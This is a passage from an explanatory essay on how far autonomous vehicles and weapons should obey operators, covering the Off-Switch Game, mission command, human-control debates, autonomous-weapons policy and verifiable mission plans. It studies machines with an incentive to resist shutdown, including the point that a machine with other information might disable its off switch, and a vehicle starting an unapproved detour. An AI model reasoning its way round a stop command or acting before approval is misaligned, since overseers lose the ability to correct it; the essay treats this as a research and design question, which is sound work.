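All of this rests on mathematics and simulation, with a formula generating the person's mistakes. A real operator can click on the wrong buoy and give an order that looks reasonable but is badly wrong, and the formula treats such large errors as unlikely. The model also needs many orders to learn what the operator wants. A boat that receives one mission a day provides few, and the operator's priorities may change with the next customer. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide when to obey, but that designers should meanwhile make them err on the side of obedience.

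### Why an uncertain machine has reason to wait

Obedience matters most when the order is to stop. A machine that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal when off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that this reason can disappear if the machine is uncertain about what the person wants.

The game has one machine and one person. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off. The machine tries to maximize the value to the person, which the person knows but the machine can only estimate.

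Suppose the survey boat could save time by crossing the ferry lane. Whether it should cross depends on the day's ferry timetable, which only the operator has. The boat's software estimates a 70 per cent chance that crossing would gain 10 units of value and a 30 per cent chance that it would lose 20. Crossing at once is therefore worth 1 unit on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the boat waits for the operator's decision, the operator allows the crossing only when it is worthwhile, so waiting is worth 7 on average. The boat loses nothing by being stopped, because the operator stops it only when crossing would do harm.

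This advantage of 6 units shrinks if the software's confidence is higher or the operator makes mistakes. If the software gives the crossing a 95 per cent chance of being worthwhile, acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting 9.5, so the advantage falls to 1. If the operator sometimes makes the wrong choice, equally often for good and bad crossings, waiting is still better in the original example as long as the operator is right more than 54 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent confidence, the operator must be right more than 90 per cent of the time.

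Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for the case where the machine's estimate follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises with the action's true value. C is the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is large when the machine is very uncertain and the person distinguishes well between good and bad actions. The second term is the loss from being overruled at random.

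Their example of the limits is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Offering the toddler a large red off switch would be irresponsible because the car's task is clear and the passenger's judgment is poor. The formula gives the same answer, since σ² is small and π′ is close to zero. However, a wrongly confident machine will treat a competent adult the same way.

Designers cannot solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated uncertainty reduces the value the machine can produce, and that the loss grows with the number of actions available to it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, in which too much certainty weakens the machine's incentive to defer to an irrational person and too little certainty makes it too inefficient to be useful. The balance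 may also shift in use, because a machine becomes less uncertain as it learns what its operator wants, and so has less reason to defer.

The game also assumes that the person is the machine's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might estimate that it would do better to disable the switch, gather the information itself and then decide. Unmanned vehicles usually have other sources because they carry sensors. In the ferry example, a boat that could receive the timetable by radio would not need the operator's answer.

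These difficulties are a reason to keep an emergency stop out of the calculation. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as having a value that does not depend on the task. Engineers can approximate this on a vehicle with a separate stop circuit that the mission software cannot override. The circuit also needs a way to reject a stop signal from the wrong sender, as the Global Hawk crash showed.

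### What discretion costs the operator

The models so far don't account for the demands on the operator's attention. Christopher Miller and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), describe a trade-off between three quantities: the operator's workload, the unpredictability of the automation, and the competence of the two together, meaning the range of situations they can handle well. To maintain a given level of competence, either the operator must make the detailed choices, which increases workload, or the vehicle must make them, which makes its behavior harder for the operator to predict. A better design can reduce both workload and unpredictability, but an operator using a given design can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

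An operator can approve every offset on all eight lines for one survey boat, but six boats would require 48 approvals, and several may arrive while the operator is dealing with a stalled engine. Miller (2005) argues in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* that delegation saves no work unless the subordinate has some authority to decide. His degrees of authority resemble the levels on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. He warns that if the vehicle acts unless the operator intervenes, the override may come too late or destabilize the system, as the 16 seconds available in Baltimore suggest. Authority can differ by task, so the survey boat might have full authority over offsets of up to 15 metres but need approval to leave the channel.

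Lower workload has another drawback when the automation stops working. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from less to more automated and calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking of people's results. A correlation of +1 would mean more automation always went with better results, and −1 would mean it always went with worse ones.

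Onnasch and colleagues found that routine performance improved with more automation, with an average correlation of +0.51 across 16 experiments. But performance got worse with more automation when it broke down and people had to take over by hand (−0.34 across nine experiments). Workload tended to fall as automation increased (−0.24), as did people's awareness of what was going on (−0.29), though results for both conflicted between experiments.

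The damage seemed greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. That figure may be unreliable, because only two of the six appear to have measured such performance. Most participants across the 18 experiments were students.

In two of the 18 experiments, people supervised unmanned aircraft, and neither fits the main pattern well. Routine performance got worse as automation increased in one, the only such result in the set, and did not change in the other. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the criteria for selecting the 18 experiments reasonable, but argue that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers cannot deduce from such data how people will perform in complex work. The results are better evidence that a sudden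 handover is dangerous than they are of how dangerous it would be for the operator of a particular boat.

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment by Rovira and colleagues that shows why choosing an action might matter so much. Participants in a simulated battle had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to engage it. Some saw only information about the possible pairings, such as distances. Others also received recommendations, as a ranked list, the top three pairings or the single best one. When the recommendations were correct, they helped more than information alone, and the single best pairing helped most. When they were wrong, accuracy fell sharply for everyone who received them, but not for those who had only the information.

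Wrong advice did more harm when the system was right 80 per cent of the time than when it was right 60 per cent of the time, because people had less reason to check it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude that designers can automate information gathering and analysis to a high degree, but should automate decisions only moderately unless they can guarantee reliability. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports another simulation with a similar division of labour, in which pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer found the target and they controlled the weapon's release than when the computer did both.

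This advice is hard to follow when nobody has time to decide. A boat that detects a scull 100 metres ahead cannot send its operator an analysis and wait for a reply. One compromise is to vary the vehicle's authority during the mission, for instance by giving it more when the operator is overloaded. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report that such adaptive automation improved performance and awareness in simulated reconnaissance missions where one person supervised several unmanned vehicles. Critics point out that automation that changes its own role is harder to predict, which brings back the problem that Miller and Parasuraman identified.

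Research on partly automated cars is also unsettled. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some earlier studies found a harmful effect on drivers' mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. A driver also feels the car brake and swerve, whereas a remote operator may have only a screen.

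### What the models leave out

No pass in the offset example ends in a collision. Suppose that letting the boat choose its own path carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a swimmer on each pass, and that the operator rates this harm at 200,000 on the same scale. This risk adds 200 to the average loss, so the boat with the 15-metre limit loses 350 and the fixed order, at 300, becomes the better choice. The comparison now depends on a probability that is very hard to measure. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk was below one in a thousand, the operator would need about 3,000 passes without a collision, which would take more than a year at eight passes a day.

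The example also draws the best offset at random, whereas an opponent would choose conditions that suit them. Someone who can feed the boat false readings can push it anywhere within its permitted range. With limits of 15 metres on each side, the largest possible error is 45 metres, compared with 30 under the fixed order and no maximum under free choice. A literal boat is vulnerable to false commands instead, and people can exploit any predictable rule, for example by using a dinghy to halt a boat that always stops for obstacles.

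The off-switch game has no penalty for waiting. At six knots, however, a boat covers 60 metres during a 20-second exchange with its operator, and the gap it planned to use may close before the operator answers. In the ferry example, waiting was worth 6 units more than acting at once, so if the penalty for delay is more than 6 units, asking is worse than acting at once.

Finally, the models include losses but not who is responsible for them. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, describes delegation as a contract in which the supervisor promises not to blame a subordinate who stays within the delegated space. Between people, this contract relies on many unstated assumptions. A football coach, for example, does not have to tell the players not to shoot their opponents. Machines have only a little of this background, such as a warning when fuel runs low, and Miller expects some surprises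 wherever explicit instructions are combined with unstated assumptions.

The blame for such a surprise falls on the operator, the designer or the employer, whose incentives may not favor the option with the lowest average loss. An operator whose employer blames them for whatever the boat chooses, but not for a barge that nobody foresaw, has good reason to give the fixed order, even though its average loss is twice as large.

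## Orders that state purpose, priorities and limits

Military commanders have long had the same reason as vehicle operators to prefer fixed orders. In January 1941, Admiral Ernest King of the US Navy complained to the fleet that senior officers habitually told subordinates how to do things as well as what to do. He attributed this partly to some officers' fear that a subordinate's mistake would keep them from being promoted. In *Unmanned Mission Command, Pt. 1*, Tim McGeehan retells the episode as a warning to officers who command unmanned craft and recommends mission command, which lets subordinates choose the method.

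### From Prussia to the commander's intent

The practice began in the nineteenth-century Prussian army as *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics. Napoleon had beaten armies that fought in rigid lines and depended on blind obedience. Prussian officers concluded that battle was too confused for a distant commander to direct, and accepted less certainty about what subordinates would do in exchange for quicker action. Superiors had to trust their subordinates' judgment, and subordinates had to trust their superiors to support anything they did in good faith. In *Initiative and Intent*, Ryan links the growing importance of initiative to battlefields that became faster and more dispersed from the eighteenth century onward.

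NATO and the armies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand all say they follow mission command today. US Army manuals mentioned conveying a commander's intentions as early as 1905, but "commander's intent" became a formal part of doctrine only in 1982. The Army divides it into the purpose, which is the reason for the operation; the key tasks, which are the activities the force must carry out; and the end state, which is the situation that should exist afterwards.

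Suppose a colonel orders a company to seize a bridge so that the brigade can be across the river by dawn. The company arrives to find the bridge destroyed. The key task is now impossible, but the company still knows from the purpose that it should look for a ford.

Many real intent statements don't work this way. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 of them, ranging from 21 to 484 words. One brigade commander at a US training centre wrote a long statement that consisted mostly of tasks for each unit, so a unit that missed its task would also fail the intent. The brigade commander conveyed the intent better when a battalion commander later asked what mattered most, replying in effect that if this battalion failed, another force could not get through.

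Orders can also leave out too much. In the Sinai campaign of 1956, the Israeli general Moshe Dayan gave brigades a target, a direction and 48 hours, and told them not to ask for reinforcements. At one point, one brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan's orders told each brigade what to reach but not how its work depended on the others, information that would matter just as much to a group of unmanned boats.

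### How often officers matched their commander's intent

*Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) describes a problem that armies share with air traffic control and nuclear power plants. A remote supervisor writes a plan that does not fit local conditions, and the people on the spot adapt it to what they think the supervisor wanted.

Shattuck's *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* describes a test of how well orders convey intent in four active-duty US Army battalions. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and prepare a counterattack, and had a week to turn it into a battalion order with an intent statement. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back to the battalion commander.

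An investigator next wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could not complete their tasks but could still serve the battalion commander's wider aim. In the other, they had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander described the response they expected from each company. The company commanders gave their responses without seeing this description, and the battalion commander judged whether those responses matched it.

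Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, giving 32 episodes. The battalion commanders judged that the response matched the one they expected in 17 episodes, or 53 per cent. In three of these, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the expected answer by luck. In three more, the response differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was thinking along the right lines. Excluding those six leaves 11 matches, or the 34 per cent that people usually quote.

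The lucky matches should not count, because luck won't repeat. The other three are more debatable, since mission command is supposed to leave room for solutions the senior did not think of. Counting them gives 14 matches, or 44 per cent. The sample is also small. Even if the 32 episodes were independent, which they were not, a result of 34 per cent would be compatible with a true rate of about 20 to 52 per cent. A company commander who did something unexpected might still have reached the end state. The safest reading is that a written intent failed to produce the expected decision about half the time or more.

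The data showed no link between the company commanders' success and how long they had served under their battalion commanders, which ranged from a week to 21 months. Those who succeeded usually worked out where friendly and enemy forces were, went back to the intent statement and coordinated with their neighbours. Those who failed generally did not refer to the statement. Some of them stuck to their assigned task while a major event nearby put the larger operation at risk, and some disagreed with their superiors about the meaning of standard terms such as "delay".

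These officers shared a profession and a doctrine, and they had briefed their plans back before the test. A briefing can confirm that a subordinate understands the plan, but it may not show what they would do if the plan fails. Machines may have an advantage because engineers can make their software compare every option with the intent statement, a step that unsuccessful officers tended to skip. But this helps only if the software interprets the statement as its writer meant it.

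Units can use the same method for training. An officer writes a few reports in which the task has become impossible or unexpectedly easy, records the senior and the subordinates as they reason aloud about the reports, and plays the recordings to both. An operator could do this with a vehicle's planning software in place of the subordinates, and run hundreds of reports through it before a launch.

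### A machine as the subordinate

Hepworth and colleagues compared the mission command principles of NATO and five national armies. No principle appears on all six lists. For the six principles they selected as most common, they compared their own view of what a machine can do with one that Robert Bunker published in 2020.

| Principle | What it asks of people | Bunker's rating for machines | Rating by Hepworth and colleagues |
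|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | Confidence in each other's competence | No | No |
| Shared understanding | A common view of the problem | Yes and no | Yes, as functional confidence |
| Commander's intent | Acting within the stated purpose and end state | Yes and no | Yes |
| Mission orders | Working from what to achieve, not how | Yes and no | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Independent action within the intent | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds |
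| Risk acceptance | Weighing the risks of acting and not acting | Yes | Yes |

They raised four ratings based on recent advances in AI and a fictional example, so the table records expert judgment, not test results. They also list as an open problem that researchers have measured how well people understand machines, but nobody has measured, or even properly defined, how well a machine understands a mission. This is a reason for caution about shared understanding.

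In the fictional example, a soldier needs surgery during a battle, and enemy air defences rule out a helicopter. The commander sends the casualty to hospital on an unmanned ground vehicle. Its software proposes three routes: a fast one across open ground, a partly covered one through trees, and a well-hidden one over steep terrain that might exhaust the vehicle's battery. The commander picks the route through the trees and orders the vehicle to prioritise concealment over speed. The vehicle must report at once if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. It must also notify the commander, with a recommendation, if leaving the planned route adds more than 5 per cent to the expected travel time. Before it leaves, the vehicle repeats back the mission, the route and the main constraints.

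The threshold in this order matters as much as the ranking. If concealment always outranked speed, the vehicle should take the steep, hidden route, which the commander had just rejected. The commander would accept only a limited delay for concealment, and the 5 per cent figure sets that limit.

On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey, so it tells the commander and carries on. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only detour that keeps the vehicle hidden adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, detects that it was not delivered, and starts the detour anyway. The commander receives the news partway through the detour and approves.

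Hepworth and colleagues treat this as the disciplined initiative a good human subordinate would show. It is probably the right choice here. On an hour's journey, the detour adds about four minutes against a threshold of three, and waiting for a reply could easily take longer than the extra minute. But this is an easy case. The order has no instruction for what to do if a message fails to arrive, and the same reasoning might lead the vehicle to start a 40 per cent detour. The approval also came after the detour had begun, so a refusal at that point would have been too late to prevent the first part.

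The wording is unclear in two other ways. "Notify me" could mean that the vehicle may proceed once it has sent the message, or that it must wait for an answer. The threshold also covers only departures from the route, so it is unclear whether the commander cares that the slower driving and the detour together add 9 to 10 per cent.

### Decisions made before launch

Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), an earlier work with the same main title, proposes making such decisions in advance. Its model is the advance care directive, in which people record what medical treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Commanders would record in an *advance control directive* what an autonomous system may do when they cannot think and respond in time.

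Devitt identifies three such situations. One person may be responsible for many vehicles at once. A system may act too fast, as a missile defence system does. Or it may act so slowly that no one can stay attentive, as when an underwater vehicle crosses deep ocean at a few knots. In simulation, planners can break a swarm's behaviour into separate decisions, slow down the missile defence and speed up the ocean crossing, so that people can judge each choice at a comfortable pace. Commanders would also work with the system in trials and exercises before authorizing it. After an incident, investigators could compare its actions with what the directive allowed.

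Ocean surveillance already uses a simple version of the slow case. The Bluebottle, an unmanned boat built by the Australian company Ocius, crosses the sea by itself, and a remote operator takes over when it needs help, for instance to avoid a collision.

The medical comparison is limited because patients decide about their own bodies, whereas a directive for a weapon endangers people who never agreed to it. A doctor can also notice when a patient's directive does not fit the case, but a vehicle needs software to do this. Devitt leaves the specific legal limits to later work and treats as an open question whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough.

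In a narrower proposal, Matthew Corbett, a US Army intelligence officer writing for the Modern War Institute, wants drones cut off by jamming to fall back on key tasks stored before launch. In his fictional example, a unit loses contact with small drones it has sent to look for enemy equipment. Each drone visits a preset series of areas and compares its camera images with a ranked list of targets. If it finds a target, it calculates the target's position and flies back towards its operator until it can transmit the result. The operator then gives it new orders.

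No single military drone had all the necessary abilities when Corbett wrote. In particular, little work existed on turning a written military intent into tasks for a machine, and the drone would have to locate itself and its targets without satellite navigation. Corbett's drone reports what it finds and does not attack. This avoids the hardest legal questions, though the unit may well shell the position the drone reports.

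Corbett chose key tasks because they are the easiest part of intent to translate into instructions, but they are also the part most likely to fail when conditions change. If the enemy equipment has moved two kilometres since the mission was planned, a drone given only key tasks will inspect the empty fields on its list and return. A human scout who knew that the unit wanted to protect a particular road would search along it.

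### The survey boat's order, rewritten

The survey boat's original order was to survey the channel between two buoys by 14:00. Here is the same order written as a commander's intent, for the case where a tanker is due.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The pilot of a tanker due at 14:30 needs the depths along the channel between the two buoys. |
| Key tasks | Run eight survey lines and send the pilot a chart. |
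| End state | At 14:00 the pilot has a chart that marks every unmeasured stretch. |
| Priorities, highest first | Send the chart on time; run every line; shrink any gaps. |
| Forbidden | Entering the ferry lane; passing within 10 metres of moored craft; showing a gap as measured. |
| Report and carry on | Any depth under 9 metres; any line the boat will not have run by 14:00. |
| Ask and wait | Going more than 40 metres outside the channel. After two minutes without an answer, skip that stretch and mark it. |

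In Miller's terms, the forbidden actions are constraints, the key tasks are stipulations, and the priorities are a policy. The last two rows treat reporting and asking separately, which the order to the casualty vehicle did not do.

When the boat meets the barge on the third line, it no longer has to stop. It goes round at a distance of at least 10 metres, rejoins the line and marks the gap. Suppose it was on course to finish at 13:45 and the detour adds a minute, so it finishes the other five lines at 13:46. Running every line ranks above shrinking gaps, so the boat waits until then to make a short pass along each side of the barge. If this takes eight minutes, it can send the chart at 13:54. If it had been running ten minutes late, it would have skipped the passes and sent the chart with the larger gap. The order also allows the boat to leave the channel by up to 40 metres, but not to cross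 the ferry lane to save time.

If the operator is instead looking for a lost anchor, the purpose, end state and priorities change. Covering the area around the third line becomes the highest priority and meeting the deadline the lowest. The boat now responds to the same barge by making the close passes immediately, and it gives up the eighth line if it has to.

The last two rows don't cover a barge moored in the channel. It would be a danger to the tanker, and any sailor who knew why the pilot wanted the depths would radio at once. The boat instead marks a gap on the chart, and the pilot learns of it at 14:00, half an hour before the tanker arrives. The operator could add a rule about moored craft, but only after thinking of that case, which was also the difficulty with the original order. Software that could reason from the purpose might send the warning without such a rule, but the operator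 would then be relying on its judgment in the cases that the numbers don't cover.

### Control or command

A survey boat that misjudges its purpose produces a bad chart, but the same mistake by a weapon is more serious. Advocates of *meaningful human control* and advocates of *meaningful human command* disagree about how far an order to a weapon can replace supervision.

Meaningful human control has no agreed definition, but Hepworth and colleagues list four elements that definitions tend to share. Operators need training and clear information about the weapon. They also need the means and time to intervene. The weapon must behave predictably and reliably. Finally, someone must be accountable for it from design to disposal. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants effective supervision and the ability to switch a weapon off in time. It also wants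 a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, would also ban those weapons, along with any that humans cannot meaningfully control.

Supporters of command object mainly to the second element. A weapon that needs a constant link is useless when the enemy jams the link, and the link also gives the enemy something to attack. Waiting for a person loses the speed that made autonomy attractive. Hepworth and colleagues add that armies already assign responsibility through command, since a general answers for a battalion without watching every soldier. McGeehan accepts close control for some machines, such as a bomb disposal robot, but argues that it defeats much of the purpose of an autonomous one.

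Constant supervision can also make decisions worse. McGeehan cites the historian Martin van Creveld on the Vietnam War, when a company commander in a firefight might have his battalion, brigade and division commanders circling overhead in helicopters, each wanting an explanation by radio.

The argument from speed will not persuade anyone who doubts that machines should make such decisions quickly. The argument from jamming is stronger because it also applies to harmless vehicles. An underwater craft, for example, often cannot keep a link to its operator. But a general's authority over a battalion works partly because soldiers can question an order, refuse an unlawful one and face trial for what they do. A drone has none of these safeguards unless engineers build in a substitute. McGeehan favours mission command but warns that algorithms may misread a novel situation, and he offers the 2010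 stock market "flash crash" as a model for a military disaster.

The two positions lead to different judgements of the strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators found no antenna through which anyone could have intervened, so the drone fails the test of control whatever its operators intended. Under the command approach, the judgement depends on the order. If the operators chose the station and accepted what would happen there, they commanded the attack and are responsible for it. That makes clear who is to blame, but it would not have protected the three people who died. Under this approach, they would have been protected only if the order had included a limit, such as a ban on attacking where people are present, and the software had been able to apply it.

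Hepworth and colleagues also describe concern about fully autonomous weapons as mostly theoretical, since it would be difficult to name one in successful use, but that description is now dated. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator. Israel's Harpy, which targets radar transmitters, arguably met the US definition of an autonomous weapon in the 1990s.

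### The US directive and the UN talks

That definition comes from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The current version dates from January 2023. In mid-2026 a White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, but no new text appears to have become public by early December.

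The Department of Defense directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". US diplomats explained in 2016 that the right level depends on the circumstances, so the vagueness was deliberate. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive leaves open both what the level is and who decides it. The directive also does not ban any particular weapon, as Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters (Breaking Defense).

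This is much closer to command than to control. The people who authorize and use a weapon must follow the laws of war and the applicable safety rules, but nobody has to watch the weapon continuously or be able to call it back. A draft 2027 defence bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would put the same phrase into law and, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, would also require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility".

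As with any order based on intent, the directive's categories may also stop fitting the situation. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which counts as a specific target group. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them down one by one, or what responsibility the commander bears if it attacks them in a way that breaks the laws of war.

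US military planners expect to delegate more to AI. In targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, the Pentagon anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true if the doctrine describes future systems and the official was describing current ones.

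At the United Nations, the experts negotiating on autonomous weapons have replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that both sides can accept. They have found it harder to agree on the details of their draft. In September 2026 the United States and Russia had several safeguards removed, according to *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, a report by the Ukrainian agency UNN based on a *Washington Post* article. The deletions included a requirement that a person verify a target chosen by AI before a strike, and the words "predictably" and "reliably".

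Campaigners still hoped that a review conference in Geneva in November would lead quickly to a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules. The conference instead gave the experts two years to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

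Removing the check on targets is a defeat for supporters of control, but removing "predictably" and "reliably" should trouble supporters of command at least as much. A supervisor with a working stop button can sometimes correct a weapon that behaves unexpectedly, but a commander who has issued an order and lost the link can rely only on the weapon behaving as it did in trials.

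## Mission plans that a machine can check and execute

An operator who expects to lose contact with a vehicle has to find any mistakes in its orders before launch. Software can help only if the order is written in a form with an exact meaning. The survey boat's rewritten order is in English, and a route planner cannot test a route against "the pilot needs the depths". Engineers have developed several forms that are more exact, which differ in how much the operator must decide in advance and in which mistakes software can find.

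### Waypoint lists

Many civil drones and small boats receive their missions in MAVLink, an open message format. Each item in a MAVLink mission has a command number and seven values. For an ordinary waypoint, these values include the position, how long to wait there and the tolerance. Planning programs usually supply a default tolerance.

The list specifies the places and their order, and leaves only the motion between them to the vehicle. Software can easily check whether a leg crosses the ferry lane or whether the battery will last. But the list does not state the operator's purpose, so software cannot check whether the list serves it, and a survey with the fourth line missing is as valid as a complete one.

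### Plays that a planner completes

Miller's playbook, the source of the "airfield denial" template, has a task model that breaks each play, or named pattern of action, into smaller tasks and eventually into actions that the vehicle's control software can perform. The operator names a play, adds any stipulations, and presses a "Finish Plan" button to send the partial plan to a planner. The planner fills in the rest or reports that no plan fits, for instance because the aircraft lacks the fuel to reach a target.

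Suppose the survey boat had a "survey area" play, and the operator called it at 13:10 with eight lines and a 14:00 deadline. The first buoy is 20 minutes away, each line takes five minutes, and each of the seven turns takes one minute. The boat would finish at 14:17, so the planner reports that no plan fits. The operator can then drop some lines or warn the pilot, instead of discovering the problem at 14:00.

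A play also limits the methods a vehicle may use. Miller gives the example of the "Hail Mary" in American football, in which several players run far downfield and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The players can run in endless patterns, and the play is still a Hail Mary. If the quarterback runs with the ball instead, it is no longer that play, even if the team gains as much ground. An operator who calls a play therefore knows roughly, but not exactly, what the vehicle will do.

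The US Air Force Research Laboratory built a control station called IMPACT around this idea, so that one operator could direct aircraft, boats and ground vehicles in defence of a base. When the operator calls a play to watch a building from the air, one program recommends a vehicle based on fuel and travel time, another plans a route that avoids no-fly zones, and a third monitors progress and warns the operator if the vehicle will arrive late (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022, *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*). *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) reports that the approach helped operators manage a dozen simulated vehicles effectively.

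*Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018), a controlled comparison, found smaller benefits. Twelve young video-game players worked in pairs, each pair sharing three or five simulated drones. They watched a building and a road, marked civilian vehicles, tracked military ones and attacked any that turned out to be armed. The study compared manual control, extra tools for managing the cameras, and three plays: watch a place, watch a route, and prepare an attack.

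| Measure | Manual | Camera tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (maximum 1) | 0.616 | 0.475 | 0.662 |
| Civilian vehicles marked correctly | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Armed vehicles attacked correctly | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Time to attack in the city | 65 seconds | 32 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |

Plays produced the highest overall score, but their lead over manual control was not statistically significant. Using five drones instead of three raised the score by more than plays did, from 0.552 to 0.617. Participants rated their workload about the same in all three conditions, although plays are meant to reduce it.

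These plays closely matched the tasks in the experiment. Other simulations have found benefits, including a game of capture the flag in which people supervised up to eight robots. In 2009, a demonstration at Fort Ord in California used plays to control a real helicopter drone and a ground rover alongside two simulated aircraft. How well operators cope when no play fits is less clear, because people who rely on plays may get out of practice at manual control.

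### A next step for every result

With a playbook, the operator may not know in advance what the planner will do if something fails. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School in California want the operator to write down before launch what the vehicle should do in that case. Their view comes partly from experience with Phoenix, an underwater vehicle they tested at sea in the 1990s. Phoenix's software ran a mission by searching a set of rules and facts for a way to achieve all the goals. Its missions succeeded, but the researchers had no general way to prove that a set of rules would always produce the mission they intended. For its successor, Aries, they used a finite set of steps and checked every possible outcome.

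*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) applies the current version of the method to four naval missions. The operator first divides the mission into goals that people already trust the vehicle to achieve. For example, a search goal for an underwater vehicle might specify a rectangle of 500 by 3,000 metres, a range of depths and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a target, and leave the search pattern to the vehicle. The operator then attaches constraints to the whole mission or to particular goals.

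Next, the operator specifies what follows each goal if it ends in success, failure or exception. Aries had only success and failure. *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2018) presented the version with exceptions, which lets a vehicle respond differently when it is about to break a constraint than when it has found nothing. An exception can also mean that time has run out or that the vehicle cannot determine whether it succeeded (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017, *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*).

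The survey boat's mission might look like this:

| Goal | After success | After failure | After an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reach the first buoy | Goal 2 | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 2. Run the eight lines | Goal 4 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 |
| 3. Measure close to whatever blocked a line | Goal 4 | Goal 4 | Goal 4 |
| 4. Send the chart | Goal 5 | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 5. Return to the dock | Mission complete | Stop and call the operator | Stop and call the operator |

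A *mission execution automaton* consists of such a table and a small program that works through it. The program starts a goal, waits for one of the three results, then looks up the next goal and starts it. In one version, the program took 14 lines of code and a five-goal mission took 28. The program works the same way whether the results come from a vehicle, a simulator or a person at a keyboard, so an operator can rehearse a mission by typing in the results.

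### What exhaustive testing guarantees

The boat's table has 15 entries, which allow 51 different sequences of results from launch to the end of the mission. An operator could go through all of them in an afternoon. Every sequence ends, because no goal leads back to an earlier one.

Such a rehearsal would expose a mistake in the table. If the boat runs all eight lines, fails to send the chart and returns safely, the mission counts as complete even though the pilot never received the depths. The school's researchers recorded something similar in one of their simulations. The vehicle searched an area, failed to collect a water sample and went home without visiting the other two areas on its list, and the log ended with "Mission Complete!" The vehicle had followed its orders, because "complete" meant only that it had returned. The software did not flag this, so a person reading the sequence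 would have to notice it.

Exhaustive testing guarantees that each combination of results leads to the goal named in the table, but not that the results are true. If the boat's sonar is faulty and the boat reports success after eight lines, the automaton moves on to sending a worthless chart. Testing also doesn't cover everything that happens within a goal. A search may involve loops and an unlimited variety of seabeds, so nobody can test it completely. The researchers therefore set a time limit after which the goal counts as failed.

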